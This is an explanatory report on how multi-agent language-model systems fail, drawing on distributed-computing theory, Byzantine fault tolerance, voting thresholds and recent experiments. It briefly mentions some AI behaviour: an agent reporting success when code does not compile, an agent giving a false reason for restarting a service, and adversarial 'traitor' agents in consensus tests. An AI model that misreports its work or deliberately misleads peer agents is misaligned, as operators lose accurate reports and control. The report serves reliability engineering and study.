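# Emergent Failures in Multi-Agent AI Systems and How to Model Them

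## Agents, faults and failures that no single part causes

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs that run on language models and affect one another while they work. In each program, called an agent, the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as input for the next choice. Most actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as a web search, a database query or a command that edits a file. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a prompt or a fixed workflow.

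A model produces each output from its context, the text available to it at that step. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines such a system as several copies of a model running side by side, each with its own context, and coordinated by code. One agent's findings therefore reach another only through a channel, which may be a message or shared state, meaning files, records, memory stores or tool lists that several agents read and change. Reid and colleagues count both as links, so two agents can form a multi-agent system even if nobody intended it. As of mid-2026 they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, but they note that different employees' assistants may encounter each other in the same documents, calendars and codebases.

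Deliberately designed multi-agent systems often have an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. One example is the research feature described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan to a memory store, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then creates subagents that search in parallel, and merges their results. On Anthropic's internal test, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat.

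Early versions also had problems when the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Nothing had crashed, and each search was a reasonable interpretation of the instruction.

### Fault, error, failure

Computer engineers have a settled vocabulary for tracing such events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

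Suppose a pricing tool returns prices in cents, but its description lists the unit as dollars. That mismatch is a fault, which stays dormant until an agent calls the tool. The agent then writes $4,900 into an order record instead of $49. The wrong record is an error. The system fails if the customer receives a bill for $4,900, but not if somebody corrects the record first. Many errors are corrected this way before they affect a user.

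The chain repeats at every boundary between components. When the pricing agent passes on the wrong figure, the pricing agent has failed, and the figure is an external fault for the invoicing agent that relies on it. For the system as a whole, it is still an error, because no customer has seen it. People who disagree about whether an agent "failed" have often just drawn the boundary in different places.

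Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines and coordinate by messages, classify faults by how freely a faulty component can behave. The table lists the usual classes from mildest to worst.

| Fault | What the component does | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Works correctly, then stops | A research agent's process runs out of memory and never reports back |
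| Omission | Keeps running but leaves out a message or an action | A coding agent finishes a change and never notifies the reviewer |
| Timing | Responds too early or too late | A price check arrives after the orchestrator has placed the order |
| Byzantine | Behaves arbitrarily, and may send different peers different things | An agent reports a file as final to the tester and as a draft to the editor |

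Some textbook classifications of failures are finer. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales separate a fail-stop crash, which other components can detect, from a fail-silent one, which they cannot. A crash is fail-stop if the agent's framework returns an error code and fail-silent if the agent never answers. *Fault tolerance*, a set of teaching notes from St. Olaf College, includes a category for response failures, in which a component performs an action incorrectly, for instance by sending a wrong value. A fluent but mistaken answer from a language model seems to belong there, although an agent can also follow its protocol exactly and misjudge the content, which the classical categories were not designed to describe.

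### Safety, liveness and the clock

The rest of this report uses two kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, for example that two agents never sell the same seat twice. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who asks for a seat gets an answer. A system needs both, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as Hillel Wayne notes in the newsletter Computer Things.

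Safety and liveness properties also differ in what can count as evidence of a violation. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, model calls and tool calls in one run. It can show the exact step at which a safety property was violated, but no finite trace can show that a liveness property was violated, because the missing answer might arrive after the recording ends. Operators avoid this problem by setting deadlines. "Answer within ten minutes" is technically a safety property, because a violation is visible at minute ten.

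How good such a deadline is depends on what anyone knows about delays. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, distinguish three cases:

- In a synchronous system there are known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one processor runs than another.
- In an asynchronous system there are no such limits.
- In a partially synchronous system the limits exist but nobody knows them in advance, or they are known but hold only from some unknown moment on.

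If there is no limit on how long a component can take to reply, a slow component cannot be distinguished from a dead one. An orchestrator that has heard nothing from a subagent for four minutes cannot tell whether the subagent is dead or is healthy and needs five minutes to reply. Waiting until minute six does not help, because a healthy subagent might need seven, and the same is true of any longer wait.

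Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, drew a theorem from this situation. In an asynchronous system, no protocol by which processes agree on 0 or 1 can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop unannounced. This holds even when every message arrives intact and no process is Byzantine. Their proof tracks the states from which both answers are still reachable, and it has two steps:

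1. Some starting state is open in this sense. If none were, one could change the processes' starting values one at a time until, somewhere, a change in a single process flipped the outcome from 0 to 1. But if that process never takes a step, the others have no way to notice the change and must decide the same thing in both cases, which is a contradiction.
2. From any open state, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message at a moment that leaves the state open. Repeat this for ever, and every message arrives, every process keeps running, and no decision comes.

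The protocol loses liveness here, so it may never give an answer, though it can still avoid giving contradictory ones. The theorem applies to deterministic processes that must reach a decision in every possible run. Fischer and colleagues mention one way around it, which is to require a decision only with probability 1.

The usual solution is a timeout, which is a guess at the missing time limit. Dwork and colleagues warn that if the guess is too short, the protocol may soon treat every processor as faulty. Guessing is particularly hard with agents because the same agent may need ten seconds or half an hour, depending on what its first search finds. In 2025, Anthropic's lead agents waited for each batch of subagents to finish, so one slow search could block the whole system.

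Partial synchrony probably describes hosted language models best, because replies usually come promptly but are sometimes delayed by unpredictable periods of overload. For such systems, Dwork and colleagues require a protocol to keep its safety properties however late messages arrive, but it does not have to reach a decision until the delays stabilize.

A quorum, the number of votes a protocol needs before it accepts a decision, makes this possible. If *n* agents vote and up to *t* of them may crash, the protocol cannot require more than *n* − *t* votes, because the rest may never come. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*t* members. They must share at least one, so that two groups cannot approve contradictory decisions unless some agent votes for both. Hence *n* must be at least 2*t* + 1. For example, five agents with a quorum of three can survive two crashes. Dwork and colleagues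 proved that 2*t* + 1 agents are also enough for crash and omission faults under partial synchrony, and that Byzantine faults raise the number to 3*t* + 1.

### Do agent teams belong in this theory?

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of language models can be treated as distributed systems because the two share four properties. Independence means each agent works from its own local context and sees only part of the task. Communication means agents coordinate by exchanging messages. Concurrency means several agents work at the same time, so one may act on old information or overwrite another's work. Fallibility means agents hallucinate or stall, much as machines crash or return corrupted data. The paper supports this argument with coding experiments on teams of up to five agents.

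Systems that lack some of these properties offer a rough check. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a router agent passes each query to a specialist, along with the entire original context. Often only one agent is active at a time. The agents in these systems have little independence and almost never run concurrently, and Reid and colleagues see minimal scope for emergent failures.

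The match is imperfect, as Mieczkowski and colleagues point out. Agents write to each other in natural language, which is open to interpretation, unlike a formally specified protocol. The agents' failures can also be semantic and probabilistic, while the classical models often assume well-defined failures.

In the borrowed theory, an impossibility result proved for components that only crash still holds when they can also misread messages, but a guarantee may fail. Avižienis and colleagues stress that the faults a system can tolerate depend on the faults its designers assumed, so a voting protocol built for crashes offers no protection when five agents all return the same wrong answer on time.

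### When a failure is emergent

A failure is emergent if every part met its own specification during the run but the system still failed to deliver its service. The specifications have to exist before the run, because otherwise anyone could choose afterwards whether a part passed or failed.

In a hypothetical case, a pump dealer uses two agents. The intake agent must summarize each customer's email accurately in at most fifty words. The pricing agent must charge the list price unless the summary mentions a discount. A customer writes three paragraphs about a broken pump, orders a replacement, and adds in the last line that the sales manager has agreed to 20% off. The summary accurately describes the breakdown and the order in forty-eight words but omits the discount, so the pricing agent charges the list price. Both agents meet their specifications, but the customer pays too much. Testing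 either agent alone against its specification would not have caught the error.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes the general pattern in the slides for *On Emergent Misbehavior*. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When they connect all three, some behaviour of C interferes with the interaction between A and B, and P no longer holds, even though A and B behave correctly and C does everything Q requires. Rushby thinks this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

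*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), a study of systems that assemble probabilities from several models, reports a measured example. A Claude model and a Llama model each estimated the probability of one side of a yes-or-no question. The estimates were 0.84 and 0.89, which add up to about 1.73 when they should add up to 1. Each number is a valid probability on its own, so the clash is emergent if the specification asks each model only for a coherent estimate on its own question. If the specification also asks for accuracy, at least one model's estimate was badly wrong, and the clash is not emergent. This pair was the worst among 1,876 groups of related questions, so it shows that such clashes occur but is little evidence of how often.

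An obvious objection is that the dealer's intake agent had a bad specification, which should have said "always keep discounts", and that "emergent" is just a grand word for an incomplete specification. Rushby partly agrees. He asks whether such failures are "emergent or just unexpected", answers that they are probably just unexpected, and traces them all to ignorance of the requirements, of the components' behaviour or of their interactions. The definitions of Avižienis and colleagues also support the objection. They judge failure against what the system is for, and when a service meets its written specification but is still unacceptable to users, they call this a specification fault.

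The objection is right that emergent failures have causes, but the category is still useful. Nothing about summarising emails implies that discounts matter. That requirement comes from the pricing agent, and somebody has to look at the two agents together to find it, so the incomplete specification is the one for the combination. Reid and colleagues conclude that, because such failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, governance should apply to the system of interacting agents.

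Much of the confusion comes from a second use of "emergent". Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) calls behaviour emergent when it is not easily predictable from the behaviour of the components. In that sense, a failure stops being emergent as soon as someone learns to predict it. Xing and Lin's *Looking Forward* (2025) combines the two ideas, describing both unpredictable behaviour and bad system-level outcomes "even when each individual agent behaves as intended". *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), a taxonomy of risks among interacting language models, is closer to the compositional sense because it includes a category of risks that do not reduce to individual components. From here on, "emergent" has only the compositional sense. An emergent failure may be entirely predictable, and much of the purpose of modelling is to predict it.

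Language-model agents make the test harder to apply, because an agent's specification is often just its prompt. Anthropic's subagents, for example, duplicated work when told to research the semiconductor shortage. None of them violated that instruction, so by that specification the duplication was an emergent failure. Anthropic later concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. By that standard, the failure was an ordinary one, because the lead agent had not given the subagents adequate instructions. Anyone who calls a failure emergent should therefore name the specification they held each agent to.

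## Fault classes for components that reason

The fault classes in the last section describe how a component can go wrong in much more detail than how a working one behaves, which classical designs take for granted. The standard way to make a service reliable is state machine replication, in which several machines, called replicas, run the same program and receive the same commands in the same order. Correct replicas then pass through identical states and produce identical outputs, so a replica with a different output must be faulty. Agents violate at least four of this method's assumptions.

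### Four broken assumptions

Classical replication protocols assume that correct components are deterministic. In *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, He and Yu (2026) imagine two agents responding to the same disk-space warning. One proposes deleting a temporary directory, and the other proposes clearing a cache. Either action may be safe and useful, but they leave the system in different states, so a replication protocol cannot accept both as correct. The designer can reduce the agents to fixed scripts or let them act outside the protocol, but neither option is attractive. He and Yu would instead define a set of admissible actions for each situation and check that every proposal belongs to it. A classical system is the special case where the set has one member. This approach is sensible, but something has to judge whether a proposal belongs to the set, and if that judge is another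 language model, its mistakes need a fault model too.

Classical designs also rely on faults leaving some visible mark, such as a missed deadline, a failed checksum or an output that differs from the majority's, but an agent's error may leave none. In another of He and Yu's examples, an incident-response agent mistakes an ordinary memory cache for a leak and reports the leak as its reason for restarting a service. The report has the right format and sits in the right place, so whoever investigates the next outage may start from false evidence. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on networks of clinical agents, warns that in diagnosis, too, an agent can reason coherently from a made-up association, and a check designed for obviously wrong outputs will miss it.

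The third assumption is that a message means the same thing to its sender and its receiver. Suppose a deployment agent tells a subagent to roll back a release but does not pass on the rule against rollbacks during peak hours. The instruction arrives intact, but the subagent follows it during peak hours and customers lose service. Formal languages reduce this problem but do not remove it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an access policy that ends in a wildcard. If one reviewing agent reads the wildcard as covering subfolders and another does not, they can approve the same text while approving different permissions. Conversely, two models may write the same permission with its fields in a different order, and a protocol that compares the raw text will count two proposals, splitting the vote so that neither passes.

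Probably the most important assumption in classical analysis is that every replica outside the faulty set applies the rules correctly. *The Honest Quorum Problem* opens with an operator who asks to raise an account from read-only to write access in a production environment. Several agents review the request. Each proves its identity, receives the same evidence, replies on time and signs a single vote. Enough approve that the change goes through, even though it crosses a boundary that should isolate the control systems. Classical analysis allows a limited number of replicas to behave arbitrarily, but here none do and the decision is still wrong. The record of votes looks just like that of a correct approval, so counting the votes more carefully would not help.

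### Seven faults and their alarms

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes seven fault classes for agents that run infrastructure together. Its model separates a shared log of observations, which is the same for every correct agent, from the beliefs each agent derives from it, such as summaries, inferences and plans. The table applies the seven classes to a hypothetical team that looks after databases.

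| Fault | What goes in | What comes out | Is there an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-stop | An alert that Database-3 is slow | Nothing | Yes, when a timeout expires |
| Stale evidence | A copy of the log that ends before Database-3 recovered | A restart of a healthy database | No, unless software checks the age of the copy |
| Hallucinated premise | A complete, current log | A claim that the disk is full, which no log entry supports | No, unless every claim has to cite an entry |
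| Poisoned belief | Another agent's unchecked claim that the disk is full | A reasonable plan for freeing disk space | No |
| Model divergence | The same log, read by two different models | Two explanations and perhaps two repairs | Yes if software compares the texts, even when both repairs are fine |
| Verifier error | A proposed action | Approval of an unsafe action or rejection of a safe one | Not for a wrong approval; a wrong rejection looks like a normal one |
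| Rollback-triggering fault | An approved deployment | A container that crashes during the deployment | Yes |

Only crashes and failed deployments reliably alert an operator. An alarm for model divergence is not much use because normal differences in wording set it off too often. Designers add a verifier to serve as an alarm, so a wrong approval lets the original fault through and gives everyone downstream a reason to stop looking for it.

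An obvious failure can leave behind one that is harder to notice. In an example from He and Yu, a brief network problem leads an agent to conclude that Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts down the database's container and notes that traffic should go to Database-1. An operator spots the mistake and restores the container. But the false conclusion is still in the agent's context, so the agent shuts the container down again when it resumes.

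He and Yu simulated this with five agents managing 100 services. When they restored only the machines, each event led to 6.4 further faults on average. When they also removed the false conclusion and repaired whatever the agents had derived from it, the average fell to 0.15. The mechanism is convincing, but the numbers are weak evidence. They come from one recorded run with models from 2024, and He and Yu say the results are not experimental validation.

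The seven classes also overlap. A hallucinated premise becomes a poisoned belief as soon as a second agent adopts it. A container that crashes during deployment is a failed action in the last section's terms, but any of the other six faults could have caused it. Model divergence is harmless if both agents choose admissible actions. The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to put alarms than for counting failures. It also leaves out many environment faults that testers inject on purpose, such as a tool returning malformed data.

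### Faults that developers have fixed

He and Yu built their classes by reasoning from examples. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, instead started from closed bug reports and merged code changes in 40 agent projects. To choose the projects, they searched GitHub for those active in June 2025 with more than 1,000 stars and at least 30 issues, kept those written in Python, and checked the remainder by hand. They then used GPT-4.1 to remove items that were not about bugs. On 68 items they had labelled themselves, the model was right 83% of the time and identified 97% of the real bugs.

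This produced 13,602 items. Shah and colleagues sampled 385 of them, in proportion to each kind of project, so 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. Two of them read the sample in batches of 25 and built the categories as they went, ending with 34 fault types in 14 categories. The paper's category counts add up to 370, which leaves 15 faults unaccounted for.

Most of these faults would be familiar to software engineers. The largest category, with 72 faults, covers dependencies and environments, such as a library that will not install on Windows. Another 59 involve misread inputs, such as a function that returns nothing when the next step expects a pair of values. The most common root cause, at 28%, is a mismatch between the data one component produces and the format another expects. In 47 cases the software mishandled errors. Some silent faults in agent systems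 start as explicit errors that ordinary code suppresses, as when one database tool hid the errors from a failed deletion.

Shah and colleagues assigned only six faults to coordination, including one that jumbled the order of parallel agents' outputs, and only three faults in the whole sample showed up as concurrency errors.

Of the 145 practitioners Shah and colleagues surveyed, 122 said the categories broadly matched their experience, but several said coordination deserved more attention. They described agents misreading each other's messages, circular dependencies between tasks, and malicious instructions spreading from agent to agent. One wrote that "the biggest problems come from coordination between agents rather than individual tool failures". Shah and colleagues conclude that future versions of the taxonomy should separate low-level synchronization bugs from failures of delegation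 and interpretation, where a well-formed message changes another agent's goal or passes on a false assumption.

Six faults out of 370 is weak evidence that coordination failures are rare, because a fault could enter this sample only if somebody noticed it, reported it to a public project and fixed it there. A misunderstanding between two agents in a company's private system would usually meet none of these conditions, and neither would a fault whose remedy is a better prompt. The survey's open comments came from volunteers, so they show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Neither source gives a usable rate, but the study does show that a team that models only exotic reasoning faults will miss most of the bugs that developers fix.

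Another respondent asked for a category covering outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, such as an agent reporting success when the code does not compile.

### Wrong judgments from agents that follow the protocol

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) defines an epistemic fault as a wrong judgment by an agent that otherwise follows the protocol. The agent authenticates, uses the right format and signs at most one vote per request. Epistemic faults include approving an invalid request, rejecting a valid one, abstaining when the group needs a vote, and misinterpreting the request.

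These faults affect the group differently depending on how they combine. In a coherent epistemic fault, several agents reach the same wrong judgment. In a dispersive one, agents make different errors, so no wrong result gets enough support to pass, but a correct one may not pass either.

Suppose five agents review requests and three approvals are enough to pass one. If three agents overlook the same policy clause and approve an invalid request, the fault is coherent and the request passes. Now suppose the request is valid, but two agents approve it, one rejects it, one abstains and one files its approval under the wrong request type. Three agents have again made a mistake, but the fault is dispersive and the request stalls.

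The table lists both forms beside the classical faults, following He and Yu's comparison. Agreement means that correct replicas never reach different decisions, and validity means that their decisions satisfy the application's rules. Equivocating means sending contradictory messages to different peers.

| Fault | Follows the protocol? | May equivocate? | Threatens agreement? | Threatens validity? | Threatens liveness? |
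|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or omission | Depends | No | No | No | Yes |
| Byzantine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent epistemic | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends |
| Dispersive epistemic | Yes | No | No | Depends | Yes |

Epistemic faults do not threaten agreement because any two large enough quorums share an agent that is not Byzantine, and that agent voted only once, even if it voted wrongly. Scattered errors by definition cannot pass a bad request on their own, so the "depends" under validity for dispersive faults presumably covers the case where Byzantine agents supply the missing votes.

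All this assumes that an agent gives every peer the same answer. A language model asked the same question by two peers may answer yes to one and no to the other without bad intent, and the peers would then face ordinary equivocation. The software around the model has to prevent this by recording and signing one answer per request and sending that answer to everyone. Without such software, an agent that is merely inconsistent belongs in the Byzantine row.

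### Is every wrong answer Byzantine?

Many designers skip these distinctions and call any wrong answer Byzantine, because an agent that receives a wrong answer cannot tell whether the sender was mistaken or malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), for example, explicitly includes "faulty Byzantine" agents, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of limited ability, uncertainty or internal errors.

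In the experiments, each team has seven agents, of which four are strong, two are weak but honest, and one is an adversary. The protocol has to allow for three Byzantine agents because it counts the weak agents along with the adversary. Under the classical rule of 3*t* + 1, tolerating three Byzantine agents requires a team of ten, while tolerating only the adversary requires a team of four.

Lee and colleagues' protocol needs only seven agents because each agent scores the replies it receives, discards up to three that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. Tolerating more Byzantine agents still requires a denser network, in which agents read more replies and use more tokens.

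Honest but mistaken agents can also improve when they communicate with stronger ones. On 100 maths problems, in a team where everyone could communicate with everyone, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 26% to 34%, while the strong agents' fell from 81% to 78%. The models were old (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini), so the exact figures matter little. But an adversary would not have improved, so Lee and colleagues describe honest but mistaken agents as only temporarily Byzantine.

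The main argument for the simplification is that it errs on the safe side. He and Yu prove that it is enough to count every agent that wrongly approves a request as Byzantine, but they call this "deliberately pessimistic". It assumes that these agents equivocate when they do not, and it does not account for honest agents that block good requests. He and Yu prefer to count Byzantine agents and estimate wrong approvals and unusable votes separately, which leads to different quorum thresholds.

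The simplification is safe only if the assumed maximum number of faulty agents, *t*, is high enough. *Beyond Federated Learning* calls hallucination a new form of the Byzantine problem, and warns that similar models may hallucinate together and so violate the independence that Byzantine protocols assume. The warning about shared hallucinations is right, but the protocols' proofs don't require independence. The proofs hold even if faulty components conspire, provided there are no more than *t* of them. Independence matters when a designer chooses *t*. A designer who finds that each of seven agents errs 5% of the time may treat their errors as independent, conclude that three simultaneous errors are very unlikely, and set *t* to two. If all seven run the same model, one misleading log entry can cause all of them to err at once.

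*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, treats wrong answers as crash faults, which reduces the required team from 3*t* + 1 to 2*t* + 1 agents. The label does not fit, because a crashed agent gives no answer. A system that faced only crashes could therefore accept the first answer to arrive.

The smaller team can still be enough if one trusted program collects all the votes, because equivocation is then impossible and *t* + 1 matching correct answers outvote *t* wrong ones. The reliability figures, however, depend on Patel and colleagues' assumption that errors are independent and seldom identical. Under that assumption, if five agents are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If the five always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single agent.

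Classifying agents as Byzantine makes sense when an attacker might control them or when they can give different peers different answers. For honest agents that sign one vote each, it is usually wasteful because it adds unneeded protection against equivocation. It can also give designers false confidence, since the more likely danger is that more agents make the same mistake than the design can tolerate.

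## Voting and agreement among agents

Voting is the usual protection against a faulty agent. The number of voters needed depends on whether a faulty agent can tell different peers different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this difficulty in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem. Several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, orders the others to attack or retreat, but some generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal generals need a procedure that ensures they all carry out the same order, which must be the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

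With three generals, one traitor can defeat any procedure for reaching agreement. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant B claims to have heard "retreat". If B is the traitor, A must obey the loyal commander and attack. But A would receive the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had ordered B to retreat. Since A cannot tell these cases apart, A attacks in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal B who heard "retreat" retreats, so a treacherous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

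Anand and Pappas (2026) state the general rule in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*: *N* agents in a fully connected synchronous network can reach exact agreement despite *f* Byzantine agents if and only if *N* is at least 3*f* + 1. Unforgeable signatures relax this limit when every message arrives on time, but not under partial synchrony.

The quorum argument for crashes, adapted to Byzantine agents, gives the same number. Two quorums of *N* − *f* agents still share at least *N* − 2*f*, but one shared agent is no longer enough because it may be Byzantine and vote for both sides. The overlap must contain at least *f* + 1 agents to guarantee that one is honest. This requires *N* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *N* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Four agents with a quorum of three can tolerate one Byzantine agent, and seven with a quorum of five can tolerate two.

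### Can language models agree on a number?

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists. A group of language models that talks things over may not find it.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agreement among agents with a very easy task. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of the starting numbers, but it makes no difference to any agent which one. In each round, every agent broadcasts a proposed number and a short justification to all the others, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop. If that hasn't happened after 50 rounds, it ends without a result.

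A few lines of ordinary code could solve this in one exchange by having every agent announce its starting number and adopt the smallest. In 600 runs without traitors, the language models succeeded 41.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in only 15.8%. Larger groups did worse, with success falling from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen. Most failed runs ran out of rounds, which is a failure of liveness. The prompt's wording contributed to the failures. Qwen3-14B succeeded 59.1% of the time when the prompt warned that traitors might be present, although none were, and 75.4% of the time without the warning.

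Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real traitors to eight honest agents. Even one traitor made the success rate collapse, again mostly through timeouts. These traitors were weaker than Lamport's because they had to send every peer the same message, but the stopping rule helped them. Stopping required votes from two thirds of the agents. With four traitors among twelve agents, that is eight votes, so if the traitors never vote to stop, all eight honest agents have to.

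Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, plus traitors who pushed their proposals towards the top or bottom of the range. Fifteen honest agents should withstand at most seven traitors, since 22 = 3 × 7 + 1. At the standard settings, though, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs with no traitors, 10% with two and 30% with four. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the difference between two and four traitors means little. But a separate set of 30 runs per setting also showed failures with the number of traitors well below the limit.

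Anand and Pappas point out that this does not contradict the theorem, since the agents were not made to follow a procedure that works. They then added part of such a procedure, a software filter that removed the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals before an agent saw them. Agreement rose to between 90% and 100% in every setting they tried. The filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% even when it allowed for six traitors and there were none, presumably because the remaining numbers were closer together. It also kept working with more than seven traitors, but only because these traitors proposed extreme values. A traitor that proposed middling numbers might get past the filter.

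These models were small, and the gap between the two Qwen models suggests that stronger ones would do better. Even so, there is little reason to have language models negotiate what a few lines of code can settle. A sensible design runs the agreement protocol in conventional software and uses the models only for judgments that software cannot make.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. Their paper, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (AAAI 2026), reports that teams of seven agents often kept giving correct answers with six Byzantine members, although the classical limit for a team of that size is two.

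The choice of faulty agents explains much of the difference. In the first experiment, the honest agent was GPT-4o mini and the six "malicious" ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models received the same instructions to solve the problem, and the listed prompts contain no instruction to deceive. For each task, Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions with known answers because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly.

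Even so, in the maths test where every agent could talk to every other, 63% of the agents' first answers were correct. If all six Byzantine agents had been wrong, at most one answer in seven, or 14%, could have been correct. More than half of the supposedly Byzantine agents' answers were therefore right before any discussion began.

A second experiment did start from 14%, with one correct Llama 3.1 agent and six incorrect Llama 3 agents. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They then adopted the answer with the highest average score, which was correct every time. But the classifier had been trained on questions with known answers, so it served as an outside verifier, and the weaker agents could not falsify its scores. The experiment also had only one honest agent, so it could not test agreement in Lamport's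 sense, which is agreement among honest agents.

Whether agents reach agreement depends as much on the type of question as on the type of traitor. An agent with a maths problem can work out the answer itself and check a peer's argument, so a single correct agent may persuade six others. Lieutenant A had no evidence except the messages, so it could not work out the answer independently. In the number game, no proposal is better than another, so arguing doesn't help and the agents need a rule about who gives way.

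*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes a further advantage of open-ended questions. Correct derivations lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones, so the correct answer can win the most votes even if fewer than half the agents find it. A vote to approve or reject a request lacks this advantage because there is only one wrong answer.

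### Thresholds for voters that make mistakes

Many practical decisions are harder to check than the answer to a maths problem but, unlike the choice of an arbitrary number, can still be wrong. For example, agents that review a change to a live system can check some of it but may still approve something harmful. For such cases, He and Yu propose Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a model that adds two budgets to the usual limit *f* on Byzantine agents. Both concern epistemic faults, which are wrong judgments by agents that follow the protocol.

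The first budget, *e*, is the largest number of these agents that the designer expects to approve the same invalid request. The second, *u*, is the largest number whose votes are unusable when the request is valid, because they reject it, abstain, time out or misread it. The quorum *q* then has to meet three conditions:

- **Validity.** An invalid request can collect *f* approvals from Byzantine agents and *e* from mistaken ones, so *q* must be greater than *f* + *e*.
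- **Agreement.** Two quorums share at least 2*q* − *N* agents. Only Byzantine agents sign contradictory decisions, so the overlap must be larger than *f*, which means *q* must be greater than (*N* + *f*)/2.
- **Liveness.** Byzantine agents may withhold their votes, so a valid request can count on only *N* − *f* − *u* approvals, and *q* must not be greater than that.

If *e* and *u* are both zero, the last two conditions reduce to the classical result that, with *N* = 3*f* + 1 agents, the only possible quorum size is 2*f* + 1.

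The table works through the conditions for ten agents, with *f* = 1 and *u* = 2.

| Condition | If *e* = 3 | If *e* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | *q* > 4 | *q* > 7 |
| Agreement | *q* > 5.5 | *q* > 5.5 |
| Liveness | *q* ≤ 7 | *q* ≤ 7 |
| Possible quorums | 6 or 7 | None |

When *e* is 3, the designer can choose a quorum of six, which still works if a third vote is unusable, or a quorum of seven, which can withstand five mistaken approvals. Treating every potential mistaken approver as Byzantine would instead require 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 = 13 agents.

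When *e* is 6, any quorum large enough to stop bad requests may also stop good ones. An eleventh agent raises the liveness limit to 8, which allows a quorum of 8, but only if the new agent does not add to *e* or *u*. If it is a copy of the agents that make the shared mistake, *e* becomes 7 and *q* must be greater than 8, which is again above the liveness limit.

Agreement is the strongest of the three guarantees. It is certain as long as honest agents sign only once and no more than *f* agents are Byzantine. Validity and liveness hold only while mistakes stay within their budgets. If each budget has a 5% chance of being exceeded, both hold at least 90% of the time.

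He and Yu also prove that no way of counting votes can remove the need for such assumptions, because the same agents could have cast the same votes on an invalid request. Guaranteeing validity therefore requires a trusted check, independent evidence or a justified limit on *e*.

### One cause, many wrong votes

The error rates of individual agents are a poor guide to *e*. Suppose five agents vote and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

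10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a misleading document fools all five agents, and that their other errors are independent. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong in about 5.1% of cases, six times as often as before. Testing the agents one by one would not reveal the difference. Adding more agents of the same kind could remove the other 0.1 percentage points, but could not bring the error rate below 5%, because the document would fool them too.

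Engineers call this a common-mode failure. He and Yu prove a general version of the floor. If the copies of one model can form a quorum by themselves, the probability of an unsafe approval is at least the probability of an event that misleads them all. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also finds a floor when a hidden factor only raises or lowers every model's chance of error. The majority's error rate then levels off above zero however many models vote.

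Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that their bugs will not coincide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986, which, as He and Yu recount, showed that separately written versions can fail together. Agents can have even more in common, including training data, prompts, search indexes and tools.

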